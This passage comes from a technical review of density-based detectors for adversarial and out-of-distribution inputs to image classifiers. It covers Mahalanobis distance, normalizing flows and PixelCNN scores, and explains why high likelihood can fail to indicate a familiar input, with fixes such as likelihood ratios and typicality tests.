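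A two-dimensional example shows what the covariance adds. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), and its two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that they usually rise and fall together. Two inputs lie equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense:

| | A = (1.5, 1.5) | B = (1.5, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.5 | 22.5 |
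| Normal inputs at least this far out | 29% | about 1 in 77,000 |

With a threshold of 5.99, which would flag 5% of normal inputs, the detector accepts A and flags B. Neither feature of B is unusual by itself, but the combination is.

The example also shows the danger of sharing a covariance matrix across classes. If we add a second class of the same size, far away, whose features have a correlation of −0.8, the two correlations cancel in the shared matrix, and A and B both score 4.5. The detector can no longer tell them apart and accepts both.

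Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by linking it to the softmax classifier, the usual final step of a neural network, which makes the probability of class c proportional to exp(w_c · φ(x) + b_c). If the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance, the term φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) is the same for every class and cancels, leaving a softmax classifier with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log(share of class c). They infer that the features of a trained network "might" be Gaussian too. But a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, since other distributions also lead to one. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original classifier. This is good evidence that the means separate the classes, but weaker evidence about how the density falls off far from the means, which matters more for detection.

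In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the Gaussian assumption on ImageNet classifiers. In a space of about a thousand dimensions, the feature vectors of a Gaussian class should all have nearly the same length. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied far more, and images with short feature vectors received normal-looking scores whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-coloured images, which tend to produce weak activations, often got through for the same reason. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the SwinV2 detector let through 58.2% of the outliers in one test set. The same method on a slightly less accurate classifier, whose features were closer to Gaussian, let through 31.3%.

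Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models and adds no settings to tune, as *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes. An earlier variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all classes together and subtracts the distance under it, so that features unusual for every class affect the score less.

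### Normalizing flows

A Gaussian has a fixed shape, whereas a normalizing flow learns its shape from the data. As Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, a flow treats each data point x as the output of an invertible function T applied to a point u from a simple distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact density of x:

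p(x) = p_u(T⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of T⁻¹. Its determinant measures how much T⁻¹ expands or shrinks the space around x. For example, if T doubles a single number, T⁻¹ halves it and the determinant is ½. The density at x = 2 is then half the standard Gaussian density at u = 1, or 0.121. The density has to halve because T spreads the same probability over twice the width.

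Determinants of large matrices are expensive to compute, so designers build flows from layers for which they are easy. An affine coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and changes only the second:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ ⊙ s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The functions s and t can be complicated neural networks, because undoing the layer only means subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by s(x₁). The determinant is the product of the entries of s(x₁). Between such layers the flow mixes the coordinates, so that every one of them eventually changes. Training adjusts the layers to raise the average log-density of the normal data, and the usual anomaly score is −log p(x).

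Flows can represent any reasonably smooth distribution whose density is above zero everywhere. Data that lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, as natural images are usually assumed to, do not meet that condition, so a flow can only approximate them with a thin layer around the surface.

von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021), in *DAAIN*, fitted a flow to the activations of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network has too many activations to model them all, so they sampled up to 1,784 fixed positions, chosen at random but evenly spread. The flow did not assign lower likelihoods to attacked images, so they based the score on the point z = T⁻¹(x). One version adds up the squares of its coordinates, which amounts to using the density formula without the determinant. Another takes the Mahalanobis distance of z from the normal points. The version that worked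 best on average builds a histogram of each coordinate over normal data and adds up log(1/hᵢ(zᵢ)), where hᵢ(zᵢ) is the height of the histogram at zᵢ.

### Predicting one pixel at a time

An autoregressive model gets its density by predicting each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained such a model, PixelCNN, on clean images alone. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, a rise of only 0.1 bits per dimension means the model assigns it a probability about 2³⁰⁷ times lower.

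To turn the likelihood into an alarm, Song and colleagues rank the input among the N training images. If T of them are no more likely than the input, its p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1).

If the model assigns an input a higher likelihood than only 499 of its 50,000 training images, the input gets a p-value of 0.01. If the model had memorised those images, ranking inputs against them would give too many false alarms. Song and colleagues checked for this and found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

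The score flags only inputs that are unusually unlikely, so one that is suspiciously likely gets a high p-value and passes. A low likelihood can show that an image has changed, but not that someone has attacked it, because harmless changes can lower the likelihood too. Random noise of up to eight levels per pixel value did so, although the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly.

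Song and colleagues also used the model to repair images. PixelDefend goes through an image and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels, then passes the result to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an attack that cut the defence's accuracy to 9% while changing each value by at most about eight levels.

### Scores that resemble densities

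Reconstruction error comes from a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it. After training on normal data, with encoder E and decoder D, the score is

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

Reconstruction-based detectors rely on the network rebuilding familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error r(x) measures how compressible an input is, not how common similar inputs are, so it is not a density. A plain grey image, for example, may be rare but easy to rebuild. Detectors for street scenes use a variant that regenerates the photograph from the network's predicted labels and compares the result with the original, so that a wrong label shows up as a mismatch.

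*FlowPure* (2025) uses a continuous flow, which moves an image gradually along a learned velocity field to remove perturbations. Its detection score is the image's squared speed at the start of the flow, on the assumption that an attacked image has further to travel than a clean one.

### Four degrees of attack-specific training

Designers can set a threshold from normal data alone, as Raghuram and colleagues do. Not every published detector works this way, and "no specific training" can describe four quite different things:

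- **Normal-only.** Designers use no attacks to fit the density, choose settings or set the threshold.
- **Attack-tuned.** They fit the density to normal data but use attacks to choose settings or the threshold.
- **Attack-weighted.** They compute several scores from normal data, such as one per layer, and use attacks to learn how much weight each score should get.
- **Attack-trained.** They train the main model on attacks, usually as a classifier that separates attacked inputs from clean ones.

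| Detector | Where attacks enter | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density alone | Nowhere | Normal-only |
| Kernel density plus a measure of the network's uncertainty | Regression on the two scores | Attack-weighted |
| LID over several layers | Regression on the layer scores | Attack-weighted |
| Neighbour counts (Raghuram and colleagues) | Nowhere | Normal-only |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer, with or without normalised features | Nowhere | Normal-only |
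| Full method of Lee and colleagues | Noise setting and layer weights | Attack-weighted |
| Flow on activations (von Baußnern and colleagues) | Threshold and choice of best version | Attack-tuned |
| PixelCNN p-value (Song and colleagues) | Nowhere | Normal-only |
| *FlowPure*, versions trained on attacked images | Training of the flow | Attack-trained |

The Mahalanobis detector appears twice because Lee and colleagues add two steps to the basic distance. They first nudge each input slightly in the direction that makes it look more normal:

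x̂ = x − η · sign(∇ₓ d²(x)),

which widened the gap between normal and abnormal scores in their experiments. Then they compute a distance at each layer and take a weighted sum. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns one weight per score, sets the layer weights using both normal and abnormal examples. Lee and colleagues also choose the size of the nudge, η, on such examples.

Lee and colleagues' results show how much detection depends on the abnormal examples used for tuning. In one test, they used a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outliers and set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images. The basic last-layer distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers. The full method detected 96.4% when tuned on other house numbers and 75.8% when tuned on FGSM attacks. Lee and colleagues describe the FGSM version as tuned only on in-distribution samples, because FGSM images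 can be made from normal ones without outside data. But those images are still abnormal examples, so the method isn't a normal-only detector.

For adversarial examples, they trained the regression on FGSM images alone and then tested it on BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (CW), an attack that uses optimisation to search for a very small perturbation. Scores held up well on BIM and CW but fell on DeepFool, where the AUROC for one CIFAR-10 network dropped from 0.92 to 0.78. Layer weights learned from one attack can therefore carry over to others, but the detector still had attack examples to learn from, and all four attacks follow the same classifier's gradients.

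A detector whose density is fitted only to normal data can still depend on knowledge of attacks at a later step, such as setting the threshold. von Baußnern and colleagues fitted their flow without attacks, to imitate a setting where future attacks are unknown, but chose a separate threshold for each perturbation and reported the best configuration for each. A real system has to use one threshold, set before anyone knows which perturbation is coming. Song and colleagues similarly acknowledge that an adaptive version of PixelDefend, which leaves some images unrepaired, is no longer "attack-agnostic", because they set its cut-off using knowledge of the possible attacks.

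Newer detectors also mix the degrees. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) estimates a mean and covariance from normal samples, then trains a binary classifier on the resulting scores. Since each score is a single number, the classifier does little more than choose a threshold, which makes the detector attack-tuned. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold using only clean images, at a false positive rate such as 2%, but its score already depends on knowledge of attacks because it counts how many "attack-relevant" features an image activates.

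Training a detector on attacks usually helps it detect attacks of the same kind. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector of adversarial patches and compares two versions of the same network, one trained with real attacks and the other with clean images plus random inputs labelled as attacks. The version trained on real attacks was generally more accurate. However, detectors trained this way depend on the choice of attacks, which *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) identifies as a general weakness.

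### The off-manifold hypothesis

A normal-only detector can catch an attack only if the attack pushes the input, or its activations, out of the region that normal data occupy. The off-manifold hypothesis is that attacks do this. It is plausible because far more directions lead off the thin data manifold than along it, and an attacker who only wants the classifier to make a mistake has no reason to stay on it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) traces this argument through several earlier papers, along with the defences other researchers built on it.

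In the EMNIST collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels never vary, so an attack that changes one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution, as Stutz and colleagues point out. Natural photographs have no such pixels. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) argues that "out-of-distribution" describes any individual image poorly, and that it is extremely hard to decide whether a photograph lies on the manifold. The paper therefore uses artificial images of squiggles, for which the answer is known. It also notes that defences based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie off the manifold have a poor record, though a defence can fail because of its design even if the hypothesis is true.

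The hypothesis is false for on-manifold attacks, such as the rotated letters of Stutz and colleagues. *Adversarial Spheres* shows how to construct such an attack for data on a sphere by running PGD and rescaling the point back onto the sphere after every step. To do the same for photographs, an attacker would need a good model of natural images.

The hypothesis can also hold for pixels but fail for activations. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* distinguishes three places where an attacked image can end up. If the image lies far from the normal data of the wrong class, a density detector catches it easily. If it lies close to those data and far from the decision boundary, detection is hardest. If it lies close to the data of both classes and to the boundary between them, density again doesn't help, but the network's uncertainty may reveal the attack.

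The paper's measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that how often an adversarial image has a lower density than the original depends on the attack. The density fell in 98.8% of cases when BIM continued well past the decision boundary, but in only 76.4% when BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, and in 70.1% for FGSM. A lower density does not guarantee detection, because it may still be within the normal range.

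An image that looks natural may still have abnormal activations. *NatADiff* (2025) uses an image generator to make natural-looking images that a classifier misclassifies. In plots of the classifier's last-layer features, these images formed separate clusters between the true class and the wrong one. This suggests that detectors that model activations might catch them, but the plots reduce many dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps, so they do not show that a fitted density would separate the clusters.

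Finally, an attack may move an input too short a distance from the normal data to trigger the alarm. Suppose normal data lie on a flat surface and an attack moves an input a distance δ straight off it. The squared distance to every training example grows by δ², so the kernel density is multiplied by exp(−δ²/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. The density falls by 98% if δ is twice the bandwidth, but by only 1% if δ is a tenth of the bandwidth, which is much less than the density ordinarily varies between normal inputs.

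## Why high estimated density does not mean a familiar input

A density detector may miss a small perturbation because the perturbed input stays too close to the normal data. It can also miss an input that looks nothing like the normal data, because the fitted model may still give that input a high density. Researchers call this second failure the likelihood paradox. They have mostly studied it with ordinary images from outside the normal data, not attacks, and they still disagree about the cause.

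### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and compared the likelihoods it assigned to new CIFAR-10 images with those it assigned to SVHN images of house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested it on MNIST digits. The table gives average bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

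| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

A gap of 1.075 bits per pixel value, over 3,072 values, makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical new CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of house-number scores is shifted, so a few odd images do not explain the average. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on this pair, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

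PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (a network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers and decodes it again) also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-10, and *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reported the effect independently. A Glow trained on house numbers does not show the reverse effect on CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

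A flow computes an image's likelihood by multiplying the density of the point z that the image maps to by a determinant. Compared with CIFAR-10 images, house numbers had a slightly lower density of z but a much higher determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image, but it still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

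For this simpler flow they could work out why. Suppose two collections have the same average image x₀, and the log-density falls away from x₀ with curvature c. Then for each collection

average log p ≈ log p(x₀) − ½ · c · (variance of the images around x₀),

and the collection that varies less gets the higher likelihood. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, but only 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Greying the images, which pulls every pixel value towards the middle of the range, raised the likelihood of both collections, as the formula predicts. The approximation is crude, and the formula does not cover the ordinary Glow, but it does identify the kind of image that benefits: smooth, low in contrast and close to the average.

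### High density with almost no probability

A density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions the volumes matter more than the densities. Take 1,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates. At distance r from the origin the log-density is

log p(x) = −½r² − 500 · log(2π),

so the origin has the highest density. But r² is a sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, which puts a typical sample at a distance of √1000, or about 31.6. Around 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0. Their log-density is about 500 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below that of the origin, so the origin is about 10²¹⁷ times as dense as the places where samples occur. A ball of radius 1 around it nevertheless has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁸⁵, and nobody will ever draw a sample from it.

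A detector that flags only low densities gives the origin the best possible score. The same may be true of a plain grey image under a model of photographs. An obvious remedy is a typicality test, which flags an input whose log-density is unusual in either direction:

|log p(x) + H| > τ,

where −H is the average log-density of normal data and τ is the threshold. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of normal samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so a value 500 nats above the average stands out at once.

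This account explains how a flow can give house numbers a high likelihood yet never generate one. It leaves open whether house numbers have high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10 or only under the fitted model.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the model is perfect and show that the problem remains. Let X be a single number with density p, and let F be its cumulative distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability of a value below x. Now describe each input by u = F(x) instead of x. The slope of F is p(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives

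density of u = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

For a standard Gaussian, the density at x = 0 is about 3,000 times the density at x = 4. Replacing x with its cumulative probability u maps these inputs to u = 0.5 and u = 0.99997, which both have density 1. The conversion loses no information, because x can be recovered from u, but a density detector now gives every input the same score. A typicality test, which compares an input's log-density with the average, also fails because the two are always equal. In higher dimensions, the same conversion works on one coordinate at a time, using each coordinate's distribution given the earlier ones.

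Le Lan and Dinh also prove two stronger results. They can construct coordinates in which the density follows essentially any ranking of the inputs, by stretching only one dimension. They can also swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen outlier without changing the overall distribution, for instance a standard Gaussian. The second result means that even if a flow learns to turn images into a standard Gaussian perfectly, this does not determine which images end up near the centre.

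One of their examples uses ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the range of the white pixels, so both have a density of about 0.001. The detector flags only the dark grey, which a viewer can barely tell from black, and misses the white pixels, which most people would pick out as anomalies.

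The argument rests on the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector's result should not depend on how the input is represented. According to appliedAI TransferLab, reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected Le Lan and Dinh's paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle. The reviewers have a point, because designers apply their knowledge through the choice of coordinates. For example, Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis detector just by rescaling its features. Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion is compatible with this. They want designers to justify the representation they use, which few do, and they note that cameras and image processing have already transformed the pixels in ways that nobody chose for anomaly detection. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee, but a density in well-chosen coordinates may still work.

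### What a flow learns from pixels

Even a perfect model of CIFAR-10 might have trouble with some outliers, but real flows also make systematic errors. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces these errors to the coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, x₁, unchanged and transforms the rest, x₂, into z₂ = x₂ ⊙ s(x₁) + t(x₁). Training favours large values of s, because the determinant is their product, and penalises values of z₂ far from zero, where the standard Gaussian has low density. The layer can combine large s with small z₂ only if x₂ is close to −t(x₁)/s(x₁), so it has to predict x₂ from x₁. If the prediction errors have standard deviation e, the best choice of s is 1/e, and halving e adds one bit per pixel value. The 1.075-bit lead of house numbers over photographs is therefore about what one would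 expect if their pixels could be predicted with half the error.

In a common design, x₁ and x₂ alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Guessing that a pixel resembles its neighbours works for clothing, digits and faces. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a flow trained on clothing and found that it filled in the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothing, with especially large values of s in the plain black background. The edges of the original image often remained visible in z, though a perfect flow would turn normal images into pure noise.

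Kirichenko and colleagues also hid the whole top or bottom half of the image at a time, which should make it useless to guess hidden pixels from their neighbours. The first layer predicted its hidden half badly, as expected, but the next two layers were almost perfect, even on digits the flow had not been trained on. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The researchers suspect that the same thing happens in ordinary flows.

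Flows can tell the datasets apart when they are explicitly trained to give one a high likelihood and the other a low one, as Kirichenko and colleagues showed. Fitting normal data alone does not train them to do this, because many different models fit the training images equally well and differ only in where they place the remaining probability. The architecture determines which of these models training produces. Restricting the capacity of the networks that compute s and t improved detection, as did fitting the flow to features from a trained network instead of pixels. Restricting capacity also removes some of the flexibility that makes flows good at generating images.

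### Estimation error or low entropy?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the paradox on estimation error. They argue that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so the true density there is zero and a perfect model would catch every house number. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) illustrates a related kind of error with a model too simple for its data. The best-fitting Gaussian peaks at zero, although values near zero are highly atypical of the data, as would happen with two narrow clusters at −1 and +1.

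Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two collections are completely separate, since even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible image a density above zero. This argument is correct but weak, because the overlap can be negligible. Gaussians centred at 0 and 10 overlap everywhere, yet a density detector separates them with an AUROC above 0.999999. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector is perfect when the distributions overlap, but the errors may be too rare to matter.

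The rival explanation appeals to entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood of a collection Q under a model p into two terms:

average of log p over Q = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

The average log-likelihood that a model p assigns to foreign images with distribution Q is lower when the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖p) or the entropy H(Q) is higher. The divergence is zero if p matches Q and grows as the match gets worse, while the entropy is low if the images vary little. Suppose the normal data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the model is exactly right, and the outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The mismatch lowers the outliers' average log-likelihood by 1.81 nats, but their lower entropy raises it by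 2.30, so it ends up higher than that of the normal data. A detector that flags low-likelihood inputs then has an AUROC of 0.06.

The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, new house numbers scored 2.057 bits per pixel value. If that model were mixed into a perfect model of CIFAR-10 with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the tiny weight would add 332 bits to a house number's total, or 0.11 bits per pixel value, for a score of about 2.17. A new CIFAR-10 image scores 3.464 under the real Glow. The mixture would therefore give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, even though in practice it would never generate a house number and no test on CIFAR-10 images could reveal the error. Estimation error explains why the model gives house numbers any probability at all, and their low entropy explains why a negligible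 amount is enough to give them high density.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains the same idea in terms of dimension. Simple images vary in few directions, so a model can concentrate a very small probability in a thin region, where the density becomes enormous. The paper proposes a detector that accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around it, exceed set thresholds. This detector did much better than likelihood alone, which the paper presents as strong support for its explanation. However, the entropy account predicts the same improvement, so the result does not favor either explanation. This detector rejects inputs with low LID, whereas the adversarial-example detector in the previous section treats high LID as suspicious. A noisy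 perturbation might therefore help an input pass the dimension threshold, leaving only the likelihood threshold to catch it.

Zhang and colleagues prove a further limit that applies however good the model is. A detector reduces each input to a single score, and for any such score, some outliers have the same distribution of scores as normal data. In a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Outliers that all lie in one direction, but whose distances are distributed like those of normal data, get the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. Every detector trained only on normal data therefore cannot distinguish some perturbations from normal data. To be testable, a claim that such a detector catches "unseen attacks" must specify a family of attacks.

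### What p(x) leaves out

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the objection more general. The aim is to find the probability that an input is an outlier, and Bayes' rule gives the odds as

P(OOD | x) / P(normal | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal)] · [P(OOD) / P(normal)].

A density detector estimates only p(x | normal), but whether an input is probably normal also depends on p(x | OOD). An input with a low density could still be more likely normal than not if outliers are even rarer in that region.

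In their example the normal data follow N(0, 1) and the outliers N(2, 1). The true density ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so the AUROC is the probability that a random outlier Y is further from 0 than a random normal input X. That happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. Both have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent, so

AUROC = Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² = 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855,

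where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Now replace the true density with a badly wrong one, centred far to the left. It ranks inputs simply by how far right they are, and the AUROC rises to Φ(√2), about 0.921, the best that any detector can do here. The wrong model wins because it no longer accepts outliers on the right while flagging normal inputs on the left.

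The wrong model also depends on luck, as the same calculation for outliers on the other side shows:

| Model centred at | AUROC, outliers around 2 | AUROC, outliers around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true density) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −2 | 0.921 | 0.145 |
| Far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

A designer who does not know where the outliers will be should prefer the true density, which scores 0.855 on either side. The wrong models do slightly better on one side and far worse than chance on the other. The example is therefore good evidence that a better density model can be a worse detector, but much weaker evidence against using density when nothing is known about the outliers.

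The same conflict occurs in real models. Li and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians to the last-layer features of an ImageNet classifier. They gradually blended the shared covariance into the identity matrix, which ignores correlations between features and treats them all as equally variable. As they did so, the Gaussians fit normal data steadily worse but became steadily better at detecting images from other classes. They also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit were poor detectors, but past a certain point, better-fitting flows had lower AUROCs.

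A diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise step by step, did no better when Li and colleagues used its denoising error as the anomaly score. The model, trained on ImageNet, detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. It could often restore noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. Like the flows that filled in digits after training on clothing, it had learned skills that work on most images.

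Detectors that use a classifier's features avoid some of these problems but have others. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because the training didn't require it to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 on dogs. Even when useful features exist, irrelevant ones can obscure them. On four ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues used both normal images and outliers to find the main directions of variation, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but directions that helped with one set of outliers made detection of other sets worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only normal data, gave little or no improvement on transformer-based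 classifiers.

To find out how much of the remaining error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both normal and outlier features. It still made errors, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses, so they overstate somewhat when they call this error irreducible for any method based on those features. The result on feature selection is more troubling for normal-only detectors, because it suggests that the information they most need is in the outliers.

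### Repairs

Likelihood ratios respond most directly to the missing term in Bayes' rule. The detector scores an input by p(x)/p_b(x), where p_b is a background model that stands in for the outliers. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so it cancels and Le Lan and Dinh's objection no longer applies. The entropy term cancels as well, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out:

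average of log(p/p_b) over Q = KL(Q‖p_b) − KL(Q‖p).

Using a ratio requires someone to choose the background model p_b. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) describes one version in which this model trains on normal images with enough added noise to destroy the objects but keep the general statistics. According to Zhang and colleagues, a ratio is the best possible test if the background matches the real outliers, but it loses power against other kinds. Such a detector therefore depends on a guess about what attacks look like, even though it needs no examples of them.

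A complexity correction makes the guess with a file compressor. It subtracts the compressed length of the image, L(x), from the flow's own code length:

score = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

An image of a house number compresses well, so the correction removes the likelihood advantage it gets from being simple. Le Lan and Dinh classify this method as another likelihood ratio, with the compressor as an implicit background model. It may work less well on adversarial examples, because pixel noise makes an image both less likely and harder to compress. The correction could therefore cancel part of the drop in likelihood that PixelDefend relied on.

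Typicality tests flag images of house numbers because their likelihoods are unusually high, but Kirichenko and colleagues note that these tests miss outliers whose likelihoods fall in the normal range. The definition of "typical" is also partly arbitrary. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the origin is extremely atypical in its distance from the centre, but Li and colleagues point out that it is typical in the average of its coordinates, which is also close to zero for ordinary samples.

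A little noise can move an unfamiliar input's likelihood through the range typical of the training data. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC began very low, rose steadily with the noise, and approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01. At some intermediate noise level, the house numbers were about as likely as CIFAR-10 images, so a typicality test would have had little basis for telling them apart.

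Kim and Yoon base a detector called SPEM on this observation. SPEM uses a network pretrained on a large image collection, such as ImageNet, to convert all the normal training images into feature vectors, which it stores. For a new input, it finds λ, the highest cosine similarity to any stored vector, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α sets the overall strength. An input with λ = 0.5 gets five times as much noise as one with λ = 0.9. The flow then estimates the likelihood of the noisy image, which is lower for unfamiliar inputs because they carry more noise. Across ten pairs of datasets, normal data again scored as more likely than the outliers.

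A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise performed about as well. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects the likelihood ordering more than content does. A less favourable reading is that the flow is just a complicated way to measure how much noise SPEM added, and the pretrained network does the detecting. In that case, SPEM is close to a nearest-neighbour detector, and its usefulness against attacks depends on whether a perturbation changes λ. A perturbation too small to change the features would add hardly any noise.

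Other fixes use more information from the model than its final likelihood. Montazeran and Köthe use the size of the gradient in each layer to measure how strongly an input would change the flow's parameters if training continued on it. Partly trained flows mostly matched or beat fully trained ones on this score, which is further evidence that a good fit and good detection are different goals. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a model built from many small distributions over subsets of the variables, and compare the average likelihoods of a batch of inputs at many points inside the model. This method beat the overall likelihood on tabular data and MNIST. A batch test can detect a change in the incoming data, but it cannot identify one attacked image among hundreds of ordinary ones.

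### Tables of data, where the paradox is rare

Nearly all the evidence for the paradox comes from images. Kim, Phee and Yoon looked for it in 47 tabular datasets from the ADBench benchmark. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal records in each dataset, scored the remaining records by likelihood alone, and compared the flow with 13 other anomaly detectors. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the runner-up. It ranked in the top two on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on only 6%.

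Kim and colleagues found no tabular dataset that met their definition of the paradox, but that definition is strict. Most of the rival detectors must beat the flow, and every one that does must win by more than a set minimum. A single narrow win therefore rules out a dataset, however far ahead the other rivals are. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and seven of the 13 rivals did better, but one was ahead by only 0.0002, so the case did not count. Kim and colleagues defend this by pointing out that most of the rivals were also below 0.5, which suggests that the dataset is simply hard. The average AUROC is better evidence because it does not depend on the definition. However, they chose each method's settings to maximise AUROC across the same datasets. The comparison is still fair, but labelled anomalies influenced the settings, so the results are not strictly normal-only.

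Their explanation is that most of these datasets have fewer than 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. Both points fit the earlier accounts. With fewer dimensions, a tiny amount of misplaced probability cannot produce an enormous density, and with weaker correlations, a flow has no general rule for predicting one value from the next.

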